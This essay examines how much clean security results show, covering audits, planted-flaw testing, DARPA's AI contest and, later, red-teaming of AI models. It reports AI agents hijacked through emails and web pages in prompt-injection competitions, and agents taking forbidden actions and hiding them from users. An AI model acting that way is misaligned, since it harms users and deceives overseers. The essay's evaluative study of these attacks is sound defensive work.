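The conditions favoured the attackers. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. If GPT-5.6 Sol did not have that extra access, these models faced an easier target than it did, as well as being stronger. AISI has also said that its ranges have no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. The result is therefore much better evidence of what these models can do against an undefended network than of their chances against a company watching for attacks.

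AI models had also soon completed AISI's earlier ranges. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of Mythos completed all the simulations AISI had at the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the hacking abilities of AI models were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, a rate at which ability on AISI's measure would grow almost sixfold in a year. If an AI model fails to break into a system, the owner should repeat the test when a stronger model comes out, even if the system hasn't changed.

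### How often clean results fail

All these cases became known because a clean result failed, whereas audited programs that stay secure get little press. For example, Euler says that its rebuilt protocol has had more than 40 reviews by over 16 firms, and that a security contest with a $1.25 million prize fund found no serious flaws. In June 2025, Euler put $500,000 into a new exchange and let anyone who could break in keep the money, but nobody succeeded. Euler has an obvious interest in publicising these results, and a later attack could still overturn them. But a reader who knew only about the 2023 theft would get a distorted picture of how audits turn out.

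Lists of thefts have the same problem. Beyer's *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) examined 218 incidents from January 2022 to March 2026 and found that 105, or 48%, had hit protocols with at least one public audit. How to interpret that figure depends on the share of all protocols that had been audited. If 90% had been, audited protocols were hit at about a tenth of the rate of the others, but if 10% had been, they were hit at about eight times the rate.

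The best available figure for this missing denominator comes from Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues (2025). *Auditing Smart Contracts* covers 4,108 DeFi protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025. About 46% had an audit before launch, and attackers hacked 4% of all the protocols within six months of launch. Even if all the hacked protocols had been audited, they would be about 9% of the audited ones, so at least nine in ten audited protocols were not hacked in their first six months.

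Landsman and colleagues' 46% is also close to Beyer's 48%. The samples differ in period and in what they include, but the comparison suggests that attackers hit audited protocols about as often as unaudited ones. Audits could still help, because developers of riskier protocols are more likely to order one. When Landsman and colleagues compared audited protocols with similar unaudited ones, they still found no clear difference in the chance of a hack. But they had only about 200 hacked protocols, so they could have missed a moderate benefit.

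Landsman and colleagues did find some evidence that bug bounties and audits by the largest firms reduce the risk. The benefit of the largest firms appeared in some tests but not in others. One of those tests produced an effect of −1.71. If that is a change in probability, it is impossible, because a probability can't fall by more than 1. The direction may be right, but the size is unreliable. The study also ranked firms by market share, which is not the same as skill.

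Audits may also show little overall benefit because so many attacks bypass the code that auditors review. In Beyer's data, stolen private keys and phishing accounted for 44% of the money lost, and a review of smart contracts would not normally cover either. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) found public audits for 68 of the 135 projects attacked in the first half of 2026. In 46 of those 68 cases, the attack used something outside the scope of every audit, such as a signing key or a website script. In 20 cases, what the attack used was within scope, and the other two cases were unclear.

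Attacks outside the scope accounted for 94% of the money lost in those 68 incidents, or 72% if two very large thefts are excluded. When the attack was within scope, the most relevant audit was typically 18 months old. Two of the three researchers work for ack3, a company that sells reviews extending beyond the agreed code, so they have an interest in showing that scope is the problem. Still, their count is consistent with the Euler and Balancer cases, where most of the audits had not covered the exploited code.

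If about 30% of the early hacks of audited protocols were also within scope, auditors' misses would have led to a hack within six months at no more than about 3% of audited protocols. This estimate is rough because it combines data from two different periods, and early hacks may more often involve flaws in the audited code.

Clean reports must miss serious flaws more often than later attacks show, because attackers don't exploit every flaw. Beyer cites a study by Perez and Livshits of 23,327 smart contracts that analysis tools had flagged as vulnerable. Attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of them, and most of the money at risk was in a small number of contracts. Some of the flags were probably false alarms, but many flawed contracts may have gone unexploited because they held too little money to be worth attacking. Balancer's rounding error went unexploited for more than four years, during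 which its audits would have counted as successes.

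## How to make a clean report informative

The strength of a clean report depends on the detection probability, which most clients have to guess. They can measure it by planting flaws, raise it by hiring a second team, or make a better guess by asking for a full record of what the testers did.

### Planting flaws

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits H. D. Mills with the idea of estimating how many errors a program has by adding some known ones. Someone other than the tester plants $t$ flaws. The tester, who doesn't know which flaws are planted, finds $s$ flaws in total, of which $c$ are planted. If planted and real flaws are equally easy to find, the tester has found the same share of both, and the number of real flaws is

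$$\frac{s\,t}{c} - t$$

For example, if the client plants 20 flaws and the tester finds 15 of them, along with 30 real ones, the estimate is $45 \times 20/15 - 20 = 40$ real flaws, so about ten remain unfound.

Luck can change the estimate a lot when the numbers are small. In one of the Air Force report's examples, a tester finds 25 flaws in a program with 20 planted ones. If five of the 25 are planted, the estimate is 80 real flaws. The estimate rises to 105 if only four are planted and falls to 63 if six are.

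If the tester finds no real flaws, the formula always gives zero, no matter how few planted flaws they found. But the share of planted flaws found estimates the detection probability, which the client can put into Bayes' rule. A tester who finds 15 of 20 planted flaws and nothing else has an estimated detection probability of 0.75. A client who was 80% sure of a serious flaw before the test should be 50% sure after it. The 95% interval for the detection probability runs from about 0.51 to 0.91, so the client's updated probability of a serious flaw could reasonably be anywhere from 26% to 66%.

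Planting only one or two flaws can expose a very weak tester, but it can't show that a tester is good. A tester with a 50% chance of finding each flaw will find both of two planted flaws a quarter of the time.

Clients should plant flaws in a copy of the system rather than the live one, where a real attacker could use them. One way to get realistic flaws is to undo old repairs. In *Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) did this by hand for 118 flaws in seven widely used programs. For each flaw, they read the original bug report, found the repair, reversed it in the current version and added code to record when a test triggered the flaw. Two undergraduates with no background in software security added more than 60 of the flaws in a semester, which suggests that a company could add a smaller set.

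### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Mills's formula assumes that planted and real flaws are equally easy to find. If the real flaws in the first example were half as easy to find as the planted ones, the tester's 30 findings would imply 80 real flaws, leaving 50 unfound instead of ten. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, calls the necessary assumptions "troubling", but says a prediction with known weaknesses is still better than a guess.

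The error can be very large. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers on programs with planted flaws, using more than 80 years of processor time. The programs also contained at least 50 natural flaws that people had already reported. The fuzzers found many of the planted flaws but none of these natural ones.

Many of the planted flaws shared a simple trigger, a match between part of the input and a particular number in the program. The fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 planted flaws on its own, but 655 when the researchers gave it a list of numbers copied from the program. A client who saw AFL find 76% of the planted flaws and nothing else might have concluded that few natural flaws remained.

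The planted flaws were also easier to reach. In three of the programs, 172 of 204 planted flaws were at most one step away from code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. Two of the natural flaws were at least two functions beyond such code.

The set-up caused part of the failure. Most of the natural flaws would go unnoticed without a memory checker, which the researchers had not switched on, and 17 were in a network tool and could be reached only with different command options. Other people had fuzzed some of these programs for years, so the natural flaws that remained were probably unusually hard to find.

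Andrews (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, used programs with known faults to check whether machine-made faults give trustworthy results in testing experiments, and reached a more favourable conclusion about them. Both findings could be right, because planted faults might show which of two methods is better without showing what share of natural flaws either would find.

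Old flaws put back into a program are more realistic, but the share that testers find can still mislead. Hazimeh and colleagues put back 118 flaws and had proof that 54 could be triggered. In a day of fuzzing, repeated ten times, seven fuzzers together triggered 43 of the 54, or 80%. Some of the proofs came from fuzzers, so the 54 probably include too many flaws that fuzzers are good at finding. The 43 are only 36% of all 118, though later changes to the programs may have made some of the others impossible to trigger.

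Clients can also use natural flaws they already know about. Thomas Murray, a firm that sells security advice, quotes the NCSC as saying that "in an ideal world" organisations "should know" what testers will find. A client with a list of known flaws could keep it from the testers and count how many they report. This costs almost nothing, but the client has to delay the repairs, and flaws its own staff found are probably easier to find than the ones everybody has missed.

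### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, used planted flaws on a large scale in a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the August 2024 semifinal, the systems found 22 planted flaws and repaired 15 (DARPA, 2024). DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the total as 59, so they found 37%. A year later, seven finalists found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first gave the total as 70, which would make the share 77%, but later corrected it to 63.

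These percentages count a flaw as found if any team found it, so a client who hired one of the systems should expect less than 86%. The two rounds also had different flaws and conditions. Zhang, Park and colleagues report in *SoK* (2026) that the semifinal systems ran under tight technical limits, while each finalist could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The systems probably improved between rounds, but the rise from 37% to 86% doesn't show by how much.

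Many of the flaws in the final were easy to find. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer under ideal conditions, and it found 34 of the 63. The organisers had made some flaws easy because they wanted to test repairs. The contest systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that the fuzzer missed (76%), which is a better measure of what they added. Similarly, a client who plants flaws can run a basic tool first and score the tester separately on the flaws the tool misses.

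The contest also produced blank results that had nothing to do with security. The final had seven phases, and the systems built by Trail of Bits and Theori stopped working after the third and fourth. They still finished the contest in second and third place. Someone who saw only their findings might have thought the programs in the later phases were clean, but the activity logs showed that the systems had stopped.

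### A second team or a longer test

A client who can pay for 20 days of testing can hire one tester for 20 days or two testers for 10 days each. Suppose each tester can recognise 60% of a system's flaws and has a 70% chance of finding each of those flaws in 10 days.

| Test | Chance of finding a given flaw |
|---|---|
| One tester, ten days | 42% |
| One tester, 20 days | 55% |
| Two testers who recognise the same flaws, ten days each | 55% |
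| Two testers with unrelated knowledge, ten days each | 66% |

The table leaves out the time it takes to learn the system. If each tester needs eight days before they can attack a complicated hospital program properly, two 10-day tests leave four useful days in total, while one 20-day test leaves 12. A longer test can therefore be better for an unusual or complicated system, while adding a second tester can be better for an ordinary website.

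Hazimeh and colleagues' study of fuzzers shows the value of both longer tests and a variety of tools. On the first day, honggfuzz was one of the best performers. Over a week, another fuzzer, MOPT-AFL, triggered 11 flaws after the first 24 hours, and honggfuzz triggered none of them. A week with honggfuzz alone would have missed those flaws, and so would a one-day test with MOPT-AFL.

The client has to decide whether to show the second team the first team's report. If the second team works without it, the overlap between the two teams' findings helps the client estimate how much both missed. If the second team sees the report, it can go straight to the parts of the system that the first team neglected, but the overlap is then much less useful for that estimate. One compromise is to hand over the report halfway through the second test and record which findings came before the handover.

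Some clients change testing firms every year or two. This brings in new knowledge for the price of one test a year, but each new firm has to learn the system from scratch. If the new firm finds a flaw, the client can check the version the old firm tested to see whether the old firm missed it.

A new firm doesn't necessarily bring different knowledge. The old firm might be able to send a tester with a different background, who could also read a colleague's notes. If only the old firm would recognise a certain type of flaw, any such flaw that developers add after the firm leaves may remain until it returns.

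### What the report should record

A client can judge a clean report much better if it includes the following:

| Information | Why the client needs it |
|---|---|
| Who tested, and what they have worked on recently | To judge which flaws they would recognise |
| Hours spent on each part of the system | To tell a proper search from a glance |
| Tools, versions and settings | To see which flaws the tools could not detect |
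| Starting access, and any help during the test | To know which attackers the test represents |
| Attacks that failed or gave unclear results | To know what the testers tried, and what to check again |
| Parts of the system that nobody reached | To leave them out of the clean verdict |
| Results on planted or known flaws | To estimate the detection probability |

Small details can change the meaning of a result. In the DARPA final, one planted flaw caused an arithmetic error that the usual memory checker could not detect. Only one of the seven systems handled it successfully. Another flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tried each input once discarded correct findings.

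Reaching a piece of code also doesn't mean testing it properly, as the FFmpeg flaw showed. In Hazimeh and colleagues' study, every fuzzer reached a faulty piece of code in the encryption library OpenSSL within about ten seconds, but triggering the flaw took up to 20 hours on average. A fuzzing report that listed only the code covered would have looked the same after a minute as after a day.

In the invented clinic example, tester C found nothing in the online booking system. C's report might read:

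> We carried out a penetration test of the online booking system and found no serious vulnerabilities.

With a record of the work, and four planted flaws, it might read:

> One tester spent 34 hours over five days on the booking system, starting with one patient account. Most of the tester's recent work has been on office networks. We attacked the two servers on the clinic's list and did not look for others. Our scanner reached 60 of about 140 pages with its default settings. We attacked the search box by hand for 20 minutes. Two of the nine replies were slow, and we did not repeat those attempts. Fourteen pages use a record number in the web address. We changed the number on two of them, and the system refused both requests. We tried one disguised program on the upload page. We did not send simultaneous requests. We found one of the clinic's four planted flaws and no other serious vulnerabilities.

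Both versions give the same verdict, but the second shows how little the clinic has learned. With a detection probability of about 0.25, a client who was 80% sure of a serious flaw before the test should still be 75% sure after a clean report. The clinic also knows what to do next. Someone can repeat the two slow attacks on the search box in an hour, and a web specialist can start with the 12 pages that C didn't check.

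Clients have to pay for the time testers spend writing all this down, and a long record can still make a poor search look thorough, as with the cheap freelancers' scanner output. Clients can check the record against a log of the testers' commands, but they should agree with the testers beforehand on what the log will contain. In the DARPA contest, teams chose which logs to upload, and Zhang and colleagues usually could not work out why a system had missed a particular flaw.

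### What the rules require

The European Union has detailed rules for "threat-led" tests of banks and other large financial firms, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target the firm. According to the preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), testers should have the highest level of skill and suitable experience in the financial industry. A firm that can't find testers who meet all the criteria may hire others, provided it deals with the extra risk.

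The active part of the test should last at least 12 weeks, compared with five to ten days for a typical penetration test. If the testers get stuck, the firm can occasionally let them past the obstacle, with the authority's agreement. Without this help, one strong outer defence could keep the testers from examining anything behind it. Afterwards, the testers and defenders replay the attack together and may try scenarios that the testers could not complete.

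In Britain, the NCSC's *CHECK Scheme Standard* sets requirements for approved companies, their testing methods and their reports. Companies must carry out CHECK tests regularly. The NCSC's *CHECK Scheme Buyer’s Guide* makes a team leader accountable for each test. Testers also hold independent professional titles, and the NCSC reviews a sample of reports, according to Pen Test Partners' *A buyer’s guide to CHECK in 2025* (2025).

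The payment-card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires a penetration test at least once a year by a qualified tester who is organisationally independent of the system. CREST, an industry body, accredits testing firms and runs exams for individual testers.

Some of these requirements should make testers more likely to find flaws, while others mainly affect procedure:

| Requirement | Likely effect on detection |
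|---|---|
| At least 12 weeks of active testing (EU) | Large for the routes the testers attack, smaller for the rest of the system |
| Help for testers who get stuck (EU) | Large for flaws behind the obstacle |
| Retrying unfinished scenarios (EU) | Useful for attacks that ran out of time |
| Skill and experience (EU, CHECK, PCI DSS, CREST) | Depends on how well the criteria measure skill at finding flaws |
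| Secrecy from the defenders (EU) | Makes the test of the defenders realistic, but may slow the search for flaws |
| Accountable team leader (CHECK) | Little direct effect |
| Independence (PCI DSS) | Little on what testers can find, more on whether they report it |
| Standard for reports (CHECK) | None on the search itself, though a fuller record makes a clean result easier to weigh |

A practical exam is a small test on known flaws, so it gives some direct evidence of skill. But it covers only the kinds of flaws the examiners chose, and the client's system may have different ones.

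EU law also requires firms that use their own staff as testers to hire outsiders for every third test. A team that mixes staff and outsiders counts as internal. The rule protects independence more than it adds variety, because it doesn't by itself require a different outside company each time.

### When the client wants a pass

Some clients order a test because a customer, insurer or regulator wants to see a good report. Suppose a system has three serious flaws. A strong tester with a 60% chance of finding each flaw would return a clean report 6% of the time. A weak tester, who probably charges less, might have a 10% chance of finding each and would return a clean report 73% of the time.

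A client could also hire several good testers and show only the cleanest report, and its readers would have no way of knowing about the others. If each of three testers independently has a 60% chance of finding something serious, there is a 78% chance that at least one report will be clean.

Clients who choose a weak tester on purpose have good reason to hide it, so it is hard to find out how often this happens. The very positive reviews of the seven cheap freelancers suggest that testers can miss a lot without losing customers, but they don't show that the customers wanted a weak test.

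Many clients want their testers to find flaws because they would bear the losses from a break-in themselves. Clients are most tempted to seek a clean report instead when somebody else would bear those losses, or when they need one to win a contract.

Making testers pay for their mistakes helps align their interests with the client's, but it doesn't give them the skill to find every flaw. Sherlock missed the flaw in Euler's code even though its own money was at stake.

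A more direct remedy is to let the people who rely on the report influence who does the test. Under the EU rules, the authority helps validate the choice of testers and follows each stage of their work. A customer without that power could ask the client to disclose every test from the past year, including the ones that found something. The customer could also have a third party plant the flaws, so that neither the client nor the tester knows what they are.

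## How much results differ when AI models are red-teamed

People who red-team an AI model try to make it do something its developer forbids, such as give instructions for making a weapon or, if it can act on a computer, leak a patient's records. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a human or automated judge counts as successful. Two teams can report different rates for the same model because they attacked it differently or judged its answers differently, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

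### What changes when the target is a model

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and comply the next time, whereas a server with a factory password accepts that password every time. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran 2,679 successful attacks. Many failed against the same model they had worked on before, though the repeat rate for Claude and GPT models was 50% or more. If a tester retries a real finding once and it fails, they could easily dismiss it as a mistake.

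People also disagree about which answers are harmful. In an early Anthropic red-teaming project, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let the attackers decide.

There is also no agreed list of a model's flaws. Ganguli and colleagues call the space of possible harms unknown and unbounded. They saw no attempts to obtain malicious programs, although their models had been trained partly on computer code. Their own staff also found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowd's data. Without a list, it is hard even to say what two red teams' findings have in common, whereas this is possible for the ten professionals on the university network.

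### Who makes the attacks

Ganguli and colleagues hired 324 US crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some workers were clearly better at attacking than others. Workers were paid per set of five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some reused one request with a word or two changed, so the total overstates how many different attacks they tried.

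The researchers assigned models to workers at random. When they adjusted for the most prolific workers and for differences in skill, their main comparisons between models hardly changed. Uneven skill seems to matter less for ranking models tested by the same workers than for judging how safe any one model is.

Later studies had more participants, and their results varied just as much. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 400 days of data from Crucible, a site where anyone can attack AI systems set up as puzzles. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, ran a month-long competition with $171,800 in prizes. Dziemian and colleagues ran a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which participants attacked AI agents through the emails, files and web pages the agents read.

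| Source | People | Attempts | Successes | Successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 | 38,961 | Rated by the attackers | About 35% |
| Mulla and colleagues | 1,674 | 214,271 | 4,214 | 2.0% |
| Zou and colleagues | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | About 3.4% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |

On Crucible, the median user made 18 attempts and the busiest made 37,698, more than a sixth of the total. About 41% of users never solved a puzzle. Success also depended heavily on which puzzles people chose. Users made 55,201 attempts at the hardest one, and about 0.03% worked. Leaving that puzzle out would raise the overall success rate from 2.0% to 2.6%.

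The number of people in a red team is therefore a poor measure of its effort. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a US public exercise in late 2024 that enrolled 457 people to attack three models. If they behaved like Crucible's users, about half would have made 18 attempts or fewer.

A single participant can also change what organisers learn from a red-teaming competition. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, one person submitted 63 nearly identical attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, the organisers might not have noticed that so many models shared a weakness.

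### People and programs

Some Crucible users wrote programs to make their attempts for them. Mulla and colleagues counted each user's work on each puzzle as one case. Only about 5% of cases involved automation. Users solved the puzzle in 69.5% of those cases and 47.6% of the others. On some puzzles, people who succeeded by hand were about five times faster than those who succeeded with automation.

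Automation probably adds less than the difference suggests, because people who write a program are likely to be more skilled and determined. The researchers also labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so they were partly comparing many attempts with few.

*AIRTBench* (2025) compared people with 11 AI models and found broadly similar patterns of success across the puzzles, with some exceptions. Three of the models each took under 20 minutes to solve a puzzle that only 6% of people had solved. But none of the 11 solved another puzzle, which 99 of 444 people had solved. Developers have since replaced these models with stronger ones, which may be able to solve the second puzzle.

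### What the rate is a share of

Participants in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues saw the model's reply before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Zou and colleagues give an average success rate of 12.7% for their competition, apparently because they divide by user sessions; successes were about 3.4% of attempts.

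A model can resist nearly all attempts and still fail in many scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate of the 13 models that Dziemian and colleagues tested, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but at least one attack worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios they counted. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 8.5%, and at least one attack worked in all 37. For an owner worried about a patient attacker, the number of scenarios in which an attack worked matters more than the rate per attempt.

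Attackers succeed much more often when they get more tries. When Zou and colleagues replayed a selection of their best attacks, models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios after one try per scenario, and most models broke them in nearly all scenarios after ten tries.

Successes in the later competition also kept rising roughly in line with attempts, whereas discoveries of software flaws usually slow down. Part of the reason is that Dziemian and colleagues removed only word-for-word duplicates, so a participant could keep scoring with a weakness they had already found. A bug bounty pays for a flaw once, and developers then repair it. Under those rules, the 63 similar attacks might have counted as a single flaw.

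The ranking of models can depend on whether attackers adapt to each one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the weakest in the live competition. But when the researchers replayed the same set of successful attacks on every model, 45% worked on Gemini, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL and 51% on Nova 1 Premier. Claude Opus 4.5 was the strongest in both tests.

### Government institutes testing together

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models, and these institutes have run joint exercises since November 2024. In the first exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested one model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and members compared their approaches. The first lesson the network drew was that small differences in method can greatly affect results.

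The task may matter even more. In a later exercise that tested agents, according to AISI, the best pass rate for any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. The best combinations of model and risk reached only 60% to 70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise based on conversation. The two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data, so the change of task may not explain the whole drop. Still, a developer who had seen only the conversational results would have had a much more favorable picture.

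In the first exercise, the member institutes debugged the code and analysed the results together. This is a good way to improve a method, but it can't show how much the institutes would have disagreed if each had attacked the model alone.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

The two companies came closer to independent testing in summer 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards for these tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models.

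Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on many points. VentureBeat reports that both found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) better than general chat models such as GPT-4.1. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests gave different impressions of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. OpenAI's main jailbreak test, which used 60 forbidden questions in about 20 altered versions each, placed it among the strong models. According to Techzine, it was one of three OpenAI models that were more willing to cooperate with misuse in Anthropic's tests, which used simulated scenarios. Both results could easily be right, because a model can be good at spotting a disguised request and still be too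 helpful in a situation that looks ordinary.

OpenAI's choice of attacks probably favoured Claude in another test, which measured whether a model follows its instructions when a user tries to override them. Red-teamers had developed the test conversations by attacking OpenAI's models, and OpenAI then replayed them on Claude. The Claude models did slightly better than o3, as OpenAI had expected. Red-teamers who had spent the same time attacking Claude might have found different weaknesses.

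Grading errors also affected the results. An automated grader gave the Claude models slightly lower scores for jailbreak resistance than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the errors and concluded that the grader caused most of the gap. In one case, a landlord wanted a polite way to discriminate against tenants. Claude Opus 4 replied with advice on lawful screening that treats everyone alike, and the grader scored this as a failure. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude, which tended to redirect requests instead of bluntly refusing them.

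### Judges who disagree

Human judges don't agree reliably either. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate the success of each of 1,000 attacks from 0 to 4. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. Among the three reviewers and the original attacker, it was 0.32. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55.

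The choice of judge also affected one of the study's main findings. Scores from a program indicated that, among models given safety training based on human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, but the attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

Most researchers now use software to judge whether an attack succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on the judging program to determine what counted as harm.

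Wan and colleagues tested how much this matters by applying eight automated judges to the same 1,040 answers. They got the answers by running an attack with 520 harmful requests on each of two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. One researcher also labelled every answer by hand and counted 48 successes. The table compares the judges' results with those labels. It includes a ninth program, a toxicity classifier, which the researchers tried but left out of their main comparison.

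| Judge | Answers flagged | Labelled successes caught, out of 48 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 68 | 41 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 27 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 13 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, harm score from 1 to 5 | 48 | 32 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no | 50 | 38 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, safety scores from 0 to 10, with criteria | 65 | 41 | 24 |
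| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 47 | 39 | 8 |
| Toxicity classifier | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A judge can get the total right by luck. GPT-4o with the 1-to-5 score flagged 48 answers as successes, which was the correct total, but 16 of them were false alarms and it missed 16 real successes. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%. Counting only the maximum score, as some papers do, would cut the rate to 1.3% with the same scores.

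The eight judges' attack success rates for the same 520 Llama 3 answers ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The judges also differed on whether Llama 2 or Llama 3 looked weaker. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama 2 the higher rate, at 4.4% compared with 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3. The hand labels showed little difference, at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3.

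The two judges made different errors. HarmBench missed 16 of the 26 attacks on Llama 3 that were labelled successful, mostly requests for misinformation such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation assessed only the answer, not the request, and often flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The gap HarmBench measured between the models was also small enough to be chance once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons they had made.

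One person made the hand labels, and another would have drawn some lines differently. For example, the labeller did not count fake news that was obviously a joke. But the judges agreed on large differences. Wan and colleagues also tried a much stronger attack, and every judge put its success rate above 65% on both models. Changing the judge matters most when few attacks succeed, which is when a developer is most likely to claim a model is safe.

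### From 39 findings to none

Suppose a developer hires a red team, which makes the same 1,040 attempts. The team has time to read only the answers its judge flags, and it reports the ones it can confirm. Assume the team agrees with the hand labels.

If the team uses the last GPT-4o judge in the table, it reads 47 answers, rejects eight and reports 39 successful attacks. If it uses the toxicity classifier instead, with the same attackers, models and answers, it reads three answers, rejects them all and delivers a clean report.

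The toxicity classifier fails because it detects abusive language, and most of the harmful answers gave their instructions politely. The team could have discovered this by labelling a small sample of answers and checking how many of the harmful ones the classifier caught. Reading some of the answers that the judge didn't flag would also help.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions that together justify comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must estimate its own quantity accurately.

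An earlier study by Huang and colleagues failed the first condition. It reported success rates of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one. But the new method collected 392 answers to each request and picked the most promising one, while the older method got a single answer. If each try has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is

$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 98\%$$

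The new method could therefore have scored much higher even if a single try was no more likely to work. Chouldechova and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by sending undisguised requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. Another study had reported 88% for its best attack on the same model, though with a slightly different judge.

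The second condition fails if the judge makes different mistakes on different models. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate will on average be

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose two models each give 100 answers, of which 50 are harmful. On the first model, the judge catches 38 of the harmful answers and wrongly flags eight of the others, so the measured rate of harmful answers is 46%. On the second, it catches 45 and wrongly flags 15, so the measured rate is 60%. The models are equally unsafe, and the judge classifies 80 of the 100 answers correctly for each. Its overall accuracy therefore would not reveal the problem, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting its errors separately for each model.

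A high success rate can also be meaningless, because the model may only be answering reasonable requests. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

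False alarms matter most when the true failure rate is low. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a model that never misbehaves will appear to fail about 1% of the time, twice the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the agent competition. Dziemian and colleagues reduced this risk by using software to check whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, which is easier to determine than whether a paragraph is harmful.

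But they usually also required the agent's reply to hide what had happened, which an AI judge scored. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the forbidden action in about 16% of attempts, and the judge found that its reply hid the action in only about half of those, so its rate was 8.5%. A client who cares about the action whether or not the user notices should use the higher figure.

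## What it shows when testers cannot make an AI model misbehave

When a model refuses every harmful request in a test, its developer may want to present the zero attack success rate as evidence of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how strong that evidence can be, which depends mostly on how rare the harmful behaviour is.

### How much a clean benchmark can prove

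Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model. If it has elevated risk, it gives harmful answers to a share $p_u$ of the test prompts. If its risk is acceptable, the share is $p_s$, which Kaur usually sets at half of $p_u$. When all $n$ prompts are independent trials and none produces a harmful answer, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds under a fixed budget. For a fixed list of prompts, the best possible result for the developer is a clean one, so the ceiling in the developer's favor is $\Lambda$ for the longest list the budget allows. Rescoring or repackaging the same results can't raise it.

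If a tester wants a clean result to multiply the odds of elevated risk by $\tau$ or less, the number of prompts must satisfy

$$n \geq \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\right]}$$

To halve the odds at a harm rate of 1%, the tester needs $\ln 0.5 / \ln(0.99/0.995)$, or 138 prompts. Kaur's figures for other cases are:

| Effect of a clean result on the odds | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
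|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut to a half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
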